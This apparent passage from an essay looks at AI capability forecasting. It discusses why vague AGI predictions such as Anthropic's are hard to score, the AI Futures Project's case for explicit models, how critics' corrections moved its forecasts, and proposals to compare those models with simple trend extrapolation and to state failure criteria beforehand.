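Some predictions are too vague for anyone to tell whether they came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* examines Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. It is now late 2026, and AI is solving famous problems in mathematics. But people could argue for years about how many disciplines count as "most" and whether an AI that proves theorems but struggles to choose research questions matches a prizewinner. "Expect" also doesn't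 specify a probability, so even if people agreed on the result, they couldn't tell how wrong Anthropic had been.

More careful definitions can have the same problem. The project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition is clear, but no company will ever have to make that choice, so outsiders will have to infer which it would choose. The time horizon may also become vague for projects that a team can divide up. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

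### The defence of explicit models

As AI Futures Project told titotal, people have to plan around some guess about AI anyway. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work soon. When a model's assumptions are written down, other people can find its errors. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for their corrections. Those corrections and a few smaller fixes lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

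titotal declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project agrees about the plans but replies that "extreme uncertainty" is itself too vague to act on. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 years, a student could ignore it, since the chance during a 40-year career would be 4%. A 10% chance before graduation would be a good reason to think again.

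The project is right that explicit forecasts make errors visible. Readers know how far off the August forecast was because it included a number for the speed-up by November. Nobody can measure the error of someone who said only that AI would improve quickly. Intermediate predictions also help, since people can check an uplift or a time horizon years before they can check a date for superintelligence.

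Finding errors has not reliably made the forecasts better. The corrections of 2025 fixed real bugs and moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder to late 2029. The same forecasters now expect an even more capable AI in 2027, and if they are right, the model was closer before the corrections. In August, Lifland and Halstead also added time to their forecasts for unknown mistakes in the model. The next big surprise moved the forecasts earlier, which suggests that unknown mistakes are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions rather than delay it.

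The extra detail also hasn't clearly beaten simple extrapolation. In late January 2026, extending METR's trend since 2023 with a single doubling time would have given a forecast within about 10% of the horizon reported in November. This was partly luck, because METR's shorter and longer trends would have missed by a factor of about two. Still, complicated models should beat this kind of forecast before people rely on them for dates, and modelers could publish the two forecasts side by side.

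A fair test would also require forecasters to keep the old versions and say beforehand what would count as failure. The November forecasters could name measurable signs of a superhuman AI researcher now, such as a company's research continuing at full speed for a month with no human researchers involved. Otherwise, they and their critics could still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the forecast came true.
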